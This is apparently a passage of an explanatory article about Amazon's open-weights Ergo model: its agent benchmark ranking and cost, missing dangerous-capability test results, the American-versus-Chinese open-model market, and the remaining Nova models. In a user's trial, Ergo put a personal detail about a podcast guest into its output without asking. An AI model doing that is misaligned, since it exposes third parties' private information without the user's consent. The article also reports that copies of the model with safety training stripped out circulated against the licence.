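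The Agent Arena Index combines user feedback with records of whether models completed their tasks. On December 4, Ergo had 1,108 points, which put it first among American open-weights models, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). After three days on the market, Ergo led Inkling 2 Small by only four points, so the order could easily change. Its cost looks like a firmer advantage, since the typical task cost $0.28, about 40% less than with MiniMax-M4, previously the cheapest open model.

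Bien ran each model only once, but his trial gives some idea of how they differ in practice. His agent turned a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary, which cost between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus 5.5. Ergo produced 20 verified links and Opus 32. Opus also followed his format more closely and asked before including a personal detail about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to, while Opus worked out the addresses from company names. Bien concluded that Opus was worth the extra money for this job.

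### Safety testing of a model that Amazon cannot recall

Amazon's safety framework requires it to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Fried, Cornelißen and Millward, 2026) includes no results from such tests for Ergo. Amazon may publish them later. It published its detailed paper on Premier about three months after releasing the model, and its paper on Nova 2 Lite about a month after that model's release.

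That delay matters more with open weights. If a test had revealed a serious problem with Premier, Amazon could have added a filter or switched the model off, but it can't do either to a copy of Ergo on someone else's server. Millward reports that AWS considers customers who download or fine-tune Ergo responsible for evaluating it and adding safeguards.

The licence forbids users from deliberately removing the model's safety training. By December 2, versions stripped of that training were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon published the weights. Amazon could take legal action against the people responsible, but that would not delete the copies.

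The tests of Premier don't show how dangerous Ergo might be, because Ergo is much better at the long technical jobs that Premier often left unfinished. Amazon called for "rigorous testing" of AI in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). It could follow its own advice by publishing the results for Ergo.

Ergo arguably adds little danger, because anyone looking for a model to misuse could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, and it mostly scores higher. This argument is fairly strong for general coding ability but weaker for biology, where models from different developers can differ a lot in what they know and what they refuse to answer. Only tests of Ergo itself would show how much danger it adds there.

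### An American alternative to Chinese models

Amazon's main case for Ergo is that many of the best open models are Chinese and some customers don't want to depend on them. DeSantis said these customers worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Gupta quotes a stronger claim that Wood made to GeekWire: "Today there really isn't a competitive, viable U.S. based open weights model".

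Demand for open models is growing. Databricks, a data company, found that open models' share of the tokens passing through its gateway rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. Cost is one reason. In a Capgemini survey that Millward cites, 59% of senior executives said their AI spending had significantly exceeded expectations.

A downloaded Chinese model keeps working whatever its maker does, so the worry about supply is weaker than it sounds. Regulation is a better reason to avoid Chinese models. A government could forbid its contractors to use them, and a contractor that had built its software around Kimi would then have to replace the model. Some customers also fear hidden flaws that they could not find by testing.

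But Wood exaggerated the gap in the market. Fried lists Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection as American suppliers of open-weights models. Another American model, Inkling 2 Small, was almost level with Ergo in the Agent Arena Index and ahead of it in general chat. Inkling has a standard open-source licence and about half as many parameters as Ergo, which makes it easier to run. Ergo looks like the best American open model for coding, but customers had other choices before it came out.

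Analysts were mostly lukewarm. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Bedrock also offers Chinese open models, and he said Amazon usually makes its own version of things it already sells. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Chris Jangareddy of Deloitte, an AWS partner, called Ergo "a step in the right direction".

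Giving away a model makes more sense for Amazon than for a company that depends on selling access to one. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on AWS, and it can tune the model and its chips to suit each other. If Ergo pushes down the price of AI models, AWS may also gain, because cheaper models encourage companies to run more of them. Ben Thompson saw a similar bet on AI as a commodity in Nova in 2024.

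### What Ergo leaves to Nova

Ergo reads and writes only text, and both Cornelißen and TrustList confirm that it does not accept images or screenshots. This is a drawback even for a coding model, because a developer cannot show it a picture of a broken web page. Amazon's Hugging Face page also lists English as Ergo's only language, whereas Amazon trained even the first Nova models on more than 200 languages.

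Ergo therefore replaces Premier for difficult text and code, but not for pictures or video. The table shows what Amazon still sells for the other jobs Nova models did.

| Job | Nova models that did it | Amazon's model for it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images and video | Lite, Pro, Premier, Nova 2 Lite | Nova Lite, Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite |
| Holding a spoken conversation | Sonic, Nova 2 Sonic | Nova 2 Sonic, Nova 2.5 Sonic |
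| Operating a website | Nova Act | Nova Act |
| Making and editing images | Canvas, Nova 2 Omni | None on general sale |
| Making video | Reel | None |
| Following a video's picture and sound together | Nova 2 Omni | None on general sale |

Two of the gaps are generating video for adverts and making Prime Video's season recaps, both of which Prasad gave in 2024 as reasons for building Nova. Omni could have helped with the recaps, since it accepted long videos and hours of audio, according to TMTPost's *Amazon Launches New Nova Models, Pioneers 'Open Training' with Nova Forge*. Amazon's own teams may still have access to Omni, or may use other companies' models.

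Amazon seems to have said little about Nova at re:Invent 2026. Herrera listed the event's themes as chips, security and governance for AI agents, and Ergo. Neither Fried nor Millward mentioned Nova in their reports on the launch. Amazon does not appear to have announced a third generation, an end date for the remaining models, or any major change to Forge or Act.

Amazon still uses the Nova name for smaller models, speech and tools. Nova 2 Lite is still the cheaper choice for simple requests and for requests that include images. Nova Forge is less tied to Nova now that its customers can also customise Ergo and other companies' open models. Act still depends on Nova because it runs on a version of Nova 2 Lite and needs vision to operate web pages. When Wood talked to Fried about what would come next, he mentioned "Ergo itself and future models".
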